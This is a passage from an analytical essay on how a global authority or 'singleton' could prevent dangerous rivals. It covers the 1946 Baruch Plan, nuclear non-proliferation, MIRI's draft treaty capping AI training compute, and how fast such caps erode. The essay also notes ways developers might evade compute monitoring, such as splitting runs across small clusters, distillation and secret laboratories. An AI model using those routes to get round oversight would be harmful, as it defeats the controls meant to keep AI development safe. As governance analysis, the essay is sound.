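| Keeping a singleton supreme | None, since only a singleton needs it | Compulsion, by definition | Nothing |

Better technology for attack or concealment makes most of these functions more likely to require compulsion, while better detection and defence make them less likely to require it. A singleton's list of core functions could therefore grow or shrink without anybody amending its mandate. Its founders would have to decide whether it should take on a function when a treaty stopped working, and whether it should give the function up once the danger passed.

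## The Baruch Plan: an attempt at a narrow world authority

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body take over every activity that could lead to a bomb and leave the rest of atomic science and industry to nations, universities and firms. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that nobody made such a proposal for any other weapon in the 1940s, and that the new United Nations Charter placed weaker obligations on states than the plan would have. The plan failed, but its designers had worked out in unusual detail what an authority with a single function would have to do.

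Five consultants to the State Department drew up the technical part of the plan in under two months. One was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Another was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. The other three were executives of a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The consultants reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the result is called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

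### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which every nation promises not to build atomic bombs and inspectors check that it keeps the promise. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so an inspector at a mine or reactor would have to find out what the owners intended to do with the product.

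Inspection on the necessary scale would also be very intrusive. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates U-235, the rare kind of uranium used in bombs, from the common kind. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads. Such inspectors would soon fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

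The consultants proposed that only an international agency be allowed to mine uranium. If nations could mine it for peaceful purposes, a mine alone would not show that a nation was breaking the rules. Under the proposal, any nation that opened a mine would already have broken them, and the others would not need to wait to see what it did with the ore. Police similarly find it easier to enforce a ban on carrying guns than a ban on carrying them with bad intentions. Barnard and colleagues still wanted inspectors, but the proposal would make violations much easier for them to recognize.

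### Dangerous and safe activities

The new agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would control only some atomic activities. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a total monopoly would change so many industrial and economic practices that nations might never accept it. The consultants therefore called an activity dangerous only if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or U-235, and building the weapon.

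| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Only the Authority |
| Separating U-235 | Dangerous | Only the Authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Dangerous | Only the Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Only the Authority |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Nations and firms, with a licence and frequent visits |
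| Running small research reactors | Safe | Nations and firms, with a licence and little inspection |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Anyone |

"Denatured" fuel contained an additive that made it useless for bombs until someone removed it. The consultants thought a nation that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say that such denaturing is not technically possible. That seems too strong for uranium, since mixing U-235 with enough common uranium does make it useless for a bomb. However, anyone with a separation plant can undo the mixing.

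The scheme relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. It also covered thorium, because a reactor that started with some uranium could turn thorium into another explosive. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also thought that, for the foreseeable future, nobody on Earth would be able to use the fusion reactions that power the sun. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, but it needed a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it.

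The Authority would have to keep revising its list as the science changed. Although it was meant to rid the world of atomic bombs, it alone would be allowed to study atomic explosives and learn how to make better ones, so that it would be the first to learn of a new danger.

### Mines, power stations and their sites

The consultants tried to give the Authority only the activities that security required, and left most research to others. Even so, it would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would have run the mines and refineries, sold by-products such as vanadium and radium, and kept the right to send geologists to re-survey any region. Someone would have had to decide how much to pay a country for its ore, and which country's mines to idle when the world had enough.

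The Authority would also have become a large electricity producer, because the reactors that made fuel for the safe power stations would have generated power themselves. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so the Authority would have produced about half of the world's atomic power. Half of today's nuclear capacity of nearly 400 gigawatts is about three times what France has. The Authority would have had to sell this electricity inside national economies over which it had no other authority.

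The location of the plants was a military question. In 1946 the large American plants were all in the United States, so other nations could rely only on American goodwill or on secret projects of their own. Even if the United States had transferred its plants to the Authority, it could have seized them back. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could arm themselves too.

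A serious drawback of this arrangement was that it would have put the means of making bombs in several countries that did not yet have them. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The balance could also conflict with economic needs. A country might need a plutonium reactor for strategic reasons but have little use for the electricity, while a country short of electricity might already have its share of reactors.

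The Authority would not have been a singleton, because any strong state could have defied it. The consultants had planned for this kind of failure by requiring that a nation such as the United States still be relatively secure if the plan or the whole international order collapsed. An authority strong enough to hold its plants against any government would not need a strategic balance, but governments could not take the plants back if that authority became a tyranny.

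### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he made the plan tougher.

In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority's control of dangerous activities but demanded swift and certain punishment. Nations would agree in advance on penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted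 to remove the veto for these violations only, because a bomb might be ready before the Council had finished debating.

Critics such as Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Council, and if they were unwilling to fight, winning a vote would not help them. The demand to give up the veto still turned a plan about uranium into a dispute over the voting rights of great powers.

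The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only after an adequate system of control, with punishments, was working. The idea was not entirely his, since Acheson's committee had already left open how long the United States would go on making bombs. But one of the first steps would have been a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan it would have given up both while the Americans kept their bombs, factories and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted from the survey and then withdrawn.

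In the speech proposing the plan, Baruch also extended its aim from controlling one technology toward general peacekeeping. He argued that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it would need a guarantee against germ weapons, gas and perhaps "war itself". He suggested that success with atomic weapons would make it reasonable to hope for control of other weapons of mass destruction. A wider aim made sense because the United States was demobilizing quickly and relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Removing the bombs alone would have changed the balance between all the other forces.

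### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later, Gromyko (1946) reversed the order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The draft would have required the United States to disarm almost at once and, because it provided for no inspectors, to trust the Soviet Union not to arm in secret.

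The Soviet position moved somewhat that autumn, as the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using papers from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned the leadership that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway cautions that this does not show Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-looking alternative helped to deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly.

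At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet objections went beyond the veto over punishment, which a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* described as the only major disagreement. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) in February, Gromyko objected that the American plan was one-sided, sought to secure a monopoly, and postponed the ban on bombs indefinitely while experts worked out a vast system of controls. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947) reported that in August he rejected detailed proposals for the agency as a threat to national sovereignty.

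According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The General Assembly approved the majority's version in 1948 without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Distrust or design

A minimalist could reply, with good reason, that the Cold War defeated the plan rather than its design. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep their atomic monopoly, which they expected to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Clearer drafting, or a negotiator less insistent about the veto, would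 probably have made no difference. The vote of 1946 is therefore weak evidence about whether a narrow authority could work among governments that wanted one.

However, distrust and the plan's design were linked. Any sequence of steps towards disarmament helps one side first, and this matters more the less the sides trust each other. Inspection posed a similar problem. The United States could not feel safe without knowing where the Soviet mines and reactors were, but it could have used the same information to choose targets for an attack. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this, since several American generals and writers favoured a preventive attack.

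Distrust also affected how much the Authority had to do. The consultants put mines and reactors under its control because they believed national rivalry would make inspection fail. Countries that trusted each other, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, might have needed only inspectors or a promise. If the consultants were right, the rivals who most need a far-reaching authority are also the least likely to agree to one.

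The Cold War explains only part of the plan's reach. Friendlier relations would have made the voting rules and the balance of plants among countries less important, but a reactor that makes plutonium can supply bombs regardless of who governs the Soviet Union. Before any negotiation began, the consultants concluded from the physics that some control over mines, separation plants and reactors was necessary. An authority over this one technology would have needed some control over mining and energy in any case, though perhaps not ownership.

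Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances. They suggest it might have been possible if the two powers had been equally strong, if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior role. Otherwise the United States could have used force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. An authority created that way would have had a narrow mandate, but its power would have come from the American threat to bomb those plants.

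### The thinner system that followed

States eventually adopted a system closer to the inspection scheme the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had advised the French delegation in the 1940s, argued in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the treaty closely resembled a Soviet proposal of June 1947. Under that proposal, governments would have kept their mines and plants, while international inspectors measured materials, investigated suspicious sites and recommended punishments to the Security Council.

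Goldschmidt regretted the delay. The United States had about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and about two dozen in mid-1948, too few for it to have hidden a significant number. By the 1980s, Goldschmidt wrote, the superpowers had tens of thousands, and no inspector could have been sure of finding them all. If he was right, controls on a weapon are much easier to verify while it is scarce.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them while they negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. Inspectors compare the material with a country's accounts, seal containers, install cameras, and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.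 But states own the mines, reactors and separation plants, the system does not cover the five powers' arsenals, and a member can leave with three months' notice.

The treaty therefore leaves inspectors with the problem the consultants had hoped to remove. A country may separate U-235 if it declares the plant and says the purpose is peaceful. Ordinary power stations use uranium with about 3 to 5% U-235, and bombs usually need about 90%. Iran enriched uranium to 60% in plants the agency knew about, while insisting it did not want a bomb. Under the 1946 plan, owning the plants would itself have been a violation.

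Secret plants are harder for the agency to deal with. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors learned the extent of its weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then asked its members for wider access, which many have granted. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

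The agency can report a violator to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. Baruch's concern about the veto seems more justified here than his critics allowed. Wallace was right that abolishing the veto would not restrain a great power, but a permanent member can also use it to protect a smaller country, as Russia and China did in May 2022 when they vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. States have also used force without the Council's authorization. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

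The thinner system has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty explains only part of this, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. Since the treaty took effect, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own.

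Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a tolerable record because governments can usually deter one another from using nuclear weapons, but the same record would be disastrous for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. An authority over such a pathogen might need the kind of ownership the consultants proposed in 1946. Giving every country an equal chance to make the pathogen if the system broke down could not protect the world.

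## Does stopping rivals require caps on compute, wealth and capability?

In 1946, making an atomic bomb required uranium, so an authority that controlled uranium could have left most of the economy alone. A singleton that has to stop every kind of rival has no single material to control. Factories, money, scientists and computers can all strengthen a rival, and nearly all of them have harmless uses. The singleton could set *absolute limits*, which are fixed ceilings on what anyone may own or build, or *relative limits*, which let others grow as long as they stay far enough behind. Relative limits would be easier to live under because they allow the rest of the world to become richer and cleverer indefinitely, but they work only while the singleton stays ahead.

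### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that a single number can measure capability. This is a simplification, since a power may be strong in cyberwar and weak at sea. Let L be the singleton's capability divided by its strongest rival's, and let k be the smallest ratio at which it could reliably defeat a challenge. If the singleton grows at a yearly rate s and the rival at a faster rate r, the lead shrinks to k after

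T = ln(L/k) / ln((1 + r)/(1 + s)) years.

Suppose a singleton starts with a lead of 10 to 1 over a rival and needs a ratio of at least 3 to 1. If the rival grows 50% a year and the singleton grows 20%, the lead stays large enough for about 5.4 years. Starting at 20 to 1 would add only about three years, while raising the singleton's growth to 40% would extend the total to more than 17 years. If both grow at the same rate, the lead lasts indefinitely, however large the rival becomes, and the singleton needs no absolute cap.

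The singleton could also equalize the growth rates by slowing the rival. In the same example, if the singleton took and kept about 55% of what the rival added each year, both would grow at about 23%. Effective control over taxation, which Bostrom included in his definition, would help it do this.

AI could shorten these times greatly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six a year. If a rival gained fivefold from more compute and threefold from better methods, its effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. If the singleton stood still, its lead would then shrink from 10:1 to 3:1 in a little over five months. Capability generally rises more slowly than compute, so this is close to a worst case.

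Rivals can also advance by copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI power and a follower six months behind, which progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has learned. In this illustrative scenario, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this share shrinks as the gap closes because less remains to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. To stay ahead, the leader only has to advance as fast as the follower's own research. That takes less than 1% of the leader's compute in this scenario, compared with the 50% it devotes to research at full speed.

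A singleton needs more than a slight lead. A large lead is harder to keep than a small one because the singleton must match the follower's own research plus everything the follower copies, and the follower copies faster when the gap is wider.

### Rivals that combine

If the singleton leads each of five equal rivals by 10 to 1 and they form an alliance, its lead falls to 2 to 1. That is below the required 3 to 1, even though no rival has grown. To be safe from the alliance, the singleton would need a lead of 15 to 1 over each member. To be safe from the rest of the world combined, it would need three-quarters of all capability. No state is near that position now. In 2024 the United States spent about three times as much on its armed forces as China did, but less than two-thirds as much as the rest of the world combined.

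A coalition's capability is not always the sum of its members' capabilities. Five armies can invade from five directions, but five mediocre AI systems may not equal one excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly criticizes standard growth models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a star of the field. If quality matters more than numbers, a coalition of weaker systems is less of a threat to an ASI. But allies can also share their secrets, and each would soon have a system as good as the best among them.

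The singleton might supervise alliances instead of capping the size of each rival. American competition law takes roughly this approach, letting a company grow by selling better products but requiring it to notify the government before a large merger. Applied to states, such a rule would reach far into politics, since two countries would need permission to form a federation or just pool their data centres. Governments can also agree on alliances in secret, so the singleton would still need some margin for those it had not noticed.

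### An enforcer that keeps improving

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* relies on a relative limit, since the watchman's self-improvement would keep raising the limit on everyone else. If the watchman had to stay three times as capable as anybody else and its capability grew by 50% a year, other people could always be as capable as it was about 2.7 years earlier. At 20% a year, the delay would be about six years. Most people would probably find a delay much easier to accept than a permanent limit.

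The watchman could need considerable resources, which it would have to earn or be given. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. If the strongest possible coalition had ten of these clusters, a watchman with no better software would need thirty. They would cost $90 billion to $150 billion and use as much electricity as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. If the coalition grew by 50% a year, the watchman would have to add fifteen clusters in the first year.

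A power can dominate militarily without dominating the economy, because tanks and missiles have little economic use. The United States spends between 3% and 4% of its national income on its armed forces. But the same AI chips can be used to plan a defence or do a company's accounts. In a world where AI did most of the work, a watchman with three-quarters of all AI capability would be by far the largest economic actor as soon as it put its chips to commercial use. It would also be auditing its competitors, and could keep any of them out of a market by finding its AI unsafe. The watchman could avoid this conflict of interest by leaving most of its chips idle, but that would be enormously expensive. It could also be funded by a tax, which someone would have to collect.

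The watchman would need much less if its software were far better than anyone else's. Reliable audits would also help, because an audited AI that nobody could turn against the watchman would not be a rival, however capable. The ratio of 3 would then apply only to AI that had escaped the audit, and the watchman might manage with a modest share of the world's chips, provided that its audits almost never failed.

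Gan distinguishes the danger of having a capable AI from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. An enforcer that had to keep improving itself to match a reckless rival would face the second danger repeatedly. Absolute limits on everyone, including the enforcer, would avoid that danger.

### A treaty with fixed limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would set such limits, possibly for decades. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and clusters of chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

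| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP but within these limits | Needs approval and monitoring; approved methods only |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

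In 2025, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so the last rule would have affected few individuals. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a forbidden run on undeclared chips would be possible but very slow. The limits were already strict when the draft appeared, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

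American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored run in writing. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and the treaty's council could limit how many chips the world made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough for a quick breakout. A developer might still evade the rules by spreading one training run over many small clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers mentions one on how seriously this threatens controls on compute.

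Gan's model helps explain why the draft limits chips as well as training. Suppose that both powers stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their systems stays the same, but if the follower starts cheating after a year, it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, it needs stricter monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, under Gan's cost assumptions, that monitoring costs more than the treaty is worth.

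### Why fixed limits would have to fall

Developers find better algorithms and data every year, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same capability out of reach for five years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^21. The draft doesn't require anyone to report a run that small, and sixteen H100s could complete one in three days.

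Estimates of the rate vary widely. Tadepalli pools four of them and gets about 2.5-fold a year, though this mostly concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less training. It finds yearly falls of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives 10-fold as a best guess, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

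| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent of a 10^24 limit after five years | Time for the limit to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1 × 10^22 | 5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 × 10^19 | 2 years |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 3 × 10^17 | 1.5 years |

The last two rows probably exaggerate what would happen over five years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^19 FLOP in about ten minutes, and it is hard to believe that anyone will soon train a model near the 2025 frontier that quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most past gains came from a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones. It estimates a total gain of about 3,400 times over a decade, but perhaps only 20 times for runs of 10^16 FLOP. A limit might therefore lose force more slowly at lower levels of compute.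 Even at the slowest rate in the table, though, it would become almost ineffective within a few years.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, lets people train it outside monitored buildings, or produces better AI chips. Medical AI and other specialized systems would be exempt. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues are not happy about restricting science, but they think that otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. A lasting cap on training would therefore also involve controlling what scientists may study, which a minimal singleton would presumably prefer to avoid.

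The restrictions would have to cover research by AI systems too. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress speeds up AI research enough to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this share as a probability. But if such acceleration happened in a hidden laboratory, the rival would not grow at a constant rate, and the singleton's lead could vanish much sooner than the formula for T implies.

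### Capability without a large training run

A rival could avoid training its AI from scratch by using *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At that rate, a developer could distill a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and stay within the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors might notice where the training data came from if the run needed approval, but nobody would check a run below 10^22 FLOP.

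Distillation is also a problem for a night watchman that earns its own income. If it sold advice, its customers could train their own models on the answers. A student model usually remains weaker than its teacher, so copying alone would probably not produce a machine that could defeat the watchman. But it might bring a rival close enough to break the 3-to-1 ratio, and the rival's own research could then close the remaining gap.

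Compute matters after training as well. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, describes models that keep improving on a task as they use more compute, even far more than they used on any single task in training. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, an early case, ran 1,600 simulations per move in training but kept getting better with many more. If general models can do the same, a limit on training does not limit what a model can achieve for an owner with enough chips.

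The draft treaty would have inspectors check how owners use their chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that dangerous use of an existing AI is much harder to recognize than the training of a new one. In August 2025 they could reply that existing systems did not seem capable enough to advance research much. By October 2026, as Tadepalli notes, AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their research.

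### When wealth becomes power

Wealth becomes power when its owner can buy something decisive, such as soldiers or an ASI, and use it before anyone intervenes. Norway's state investment fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and nobody regards it as a military threat. The East India Company began as a commercial venture, but by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with a private army of about 250,000 men.

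Rules on use can replace caps on ownership only if the authority can detect a conversion to forbidden use and respond before it is complete. Converting factories can take years. American factories built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. An authority that wanted to stop this build-up could have let Americans own any number of car factories and watched for the first ones to switch to bombers. A data centre, however, can switch from analysing X-rays to a forbidden training run in an afternoon.

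Scher and colleagues try to meet this condition without confiscating chips. Large data centres could stay in private hands if inspectors monitored them continuously. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Slow cables between the chips would also help, because with 2025 methods they were fast enough for running an existing model but not for training a large new one. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give far more warning, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

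Inspectors who usually fail can still deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, although anyone who tried it anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Two calculating governments might accept this, but a singleton that also had to stop fanatics could not, because fanatics may try despite the odds.

A fixed cap on wealth would become less effective over time, just as a fixed cap on compute does. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that now needs a $5 billion cluster would need less than $30 million worth of the same chips in five years. If the singleton kept the wealth limit at the price of a dangerous system, the limit would at first affect only governments, large companies and the very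 rich, but five years later it would also affect the owner of a few hotels. Tracking the chips would be far less intrusive than tracking everyone who could afford them.

Money can also buy influence over the singleton itself. A rich family could not outfight a night watchman, but it might bribe the people who interpret its mandate. The singleton could ban bribery, but it would be harder to stop the family from legally funding newspapers, scholars and political parties. This seems the best reason to limit wealth directly, and it is stronger for a singleton run by elected officials than for an ASI with fixed goals.

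### When relative limits are enough

A singleton can rely on relative limits only if it grows at least as fast as any coalition that could form before it had time to respond, or if it can slow that coalition down. Digital minds that copied themselves every few days, or settlers in space, could make this impossible unless the singleton controlled them in some other way.

The singleton also needs a margin for errors and surprises. If its rivals might be twice as strong as it thinks, it needs an apparent lead of 6 to 1 to be sure of 3 to 1. Breakthroughs require a larger margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold. If a rival secretly made a comparable discovery and its capability rose in proportion, a lead of 10 to 1 would shrink to 1.4 to 1. To keep a lead of 3 to 1, the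 singleton would have to start with about 22 to 1.

Even an enormous lead protects the singleton only from rivals, not from a pathogen that kills billions before anyone notices or an ASI that its makers cannot control. Such dangers call for absolute limits on the dangerous thing itself, whoever owns it, and the limits in the MIRI draft are mainly of this kind. A trustworthy ASI with a long head start might detect uncontrolled AI early and stop it, and could then allow far more computing than the draft does. A council of governments whose own companies held most of the world's chips would have no such lead and would probably need the caps.

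## Who decides which new technologies are dangerous

A singleton that sets absolute limits on dangerous technologies must know which ones are dangerous, but its founders cannot list technologies that nobody has invented yet. A mandate to block existential threats therefore includes the power to decide what counts as one. If the singleton wrongly classified a new kind of vaccine research as a threat, it could stop the research without exceeding its mandate.

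How far this power reaches depends on how the authority defines "technology". Bostrom uses the word to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, any of which could in principle be a black ball. That breadth makes sense for a philosopher who does not want to overlook a danger, but an authority that adopted the same definition could ban a political party because its doctrine might one day lead to nuclear war.

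### The limits of an authority's own powers

Lawyers call the power to decide the extent of one's own powers *competence-competence*. The International Court of Justice has this power, so if two states disagree about whether the court may hear a case, the court decides. Otherwise, a state could escape any case by denying that the court had jurisdiction. The power is fairly safe in this instance because the court has no police and depends on governments to carry out its rulings.

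The UN Security Council has a similar but stronger power. Under the Charter, the Council determines whether something is a threat to the peace, and no court has clear authority to overrule it. In September 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. Few governments objected, because the resolution called for medical help, but the Council legally needs the same finding before it can impose sanctions or authorize military action.

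Sometimes two bodies both claim the final say. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without properly justifying the programme, although the European Union's court had approved it. The bank supplied more documents, the German parliament accepted them, and the bond-buying continued. Neither court could overrule the other, so they had to find another way to settle the dispute, which a singleton would not need to do because it would have no equal.

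### Lists and criteria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances, such as sarin, that have few uses except as weapons. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than set amounts of these chemicals and admit inspectors. A company can therefore look up a chemical before it builds a plant. The consultants of 1946 wanted similar clarity when they divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities.

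A list handles unforeseen inventions badly. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret from the 1970s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, published formulas in a book in 2008. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until November 2019, about 20 months after an attacker used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Any member government can propose a change to the list, and if another objects, the members decide together. A company that thinks a listing is mistaken has to persuade its government to propose a change.

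The drafters expected gaps in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of listed chemicals, so they included a general-purpose criterion. It bans all toxic chemicals, listed or not, unless their owners intend them for permitted purposes and hold types and amounts that fit those purposes. Using a Novichok as a weapon was therefore illegal long before governments agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules in 2019. Inspectors mainly use the schedules to decide where to look. The Biological Weapons Convention has a general-purpose criterion but no schedules. Governments signed it in 1972, before biologists had learned to move genes freely between species, and did not need to amend it to cover engineered germs.

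Somebody has to judge what a chemical or a laboratory is for. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and its members took until 2021 to decide, by a vote of 85 to 10, that this permission does not cover spraying such drugs. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work, but only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The Biological Weapons Convention provides no other body to hear such complaints, and a permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself.

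Under both conventions, the test is what people intend, which would not be enough for a singleton guarding against black balls. A biologist trying to cure a disease might discover an easy way to make a deadly virus. The singleton would have to predict what others could do with the discovery, which the biologist might not know.

### Secrecy from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a broader form of control. Information about designing atomic weapons or producing their materials is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret", because it applies even to an idea that a private citizen has at home. The rule immediately covers unforeseen inventions, but only those about atomic energy. In 2001, for example, the US Department of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

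Appealing is difficult. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The magazine's lawyers could see the government's secret evidence but could not discuss it with their clients. That September a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

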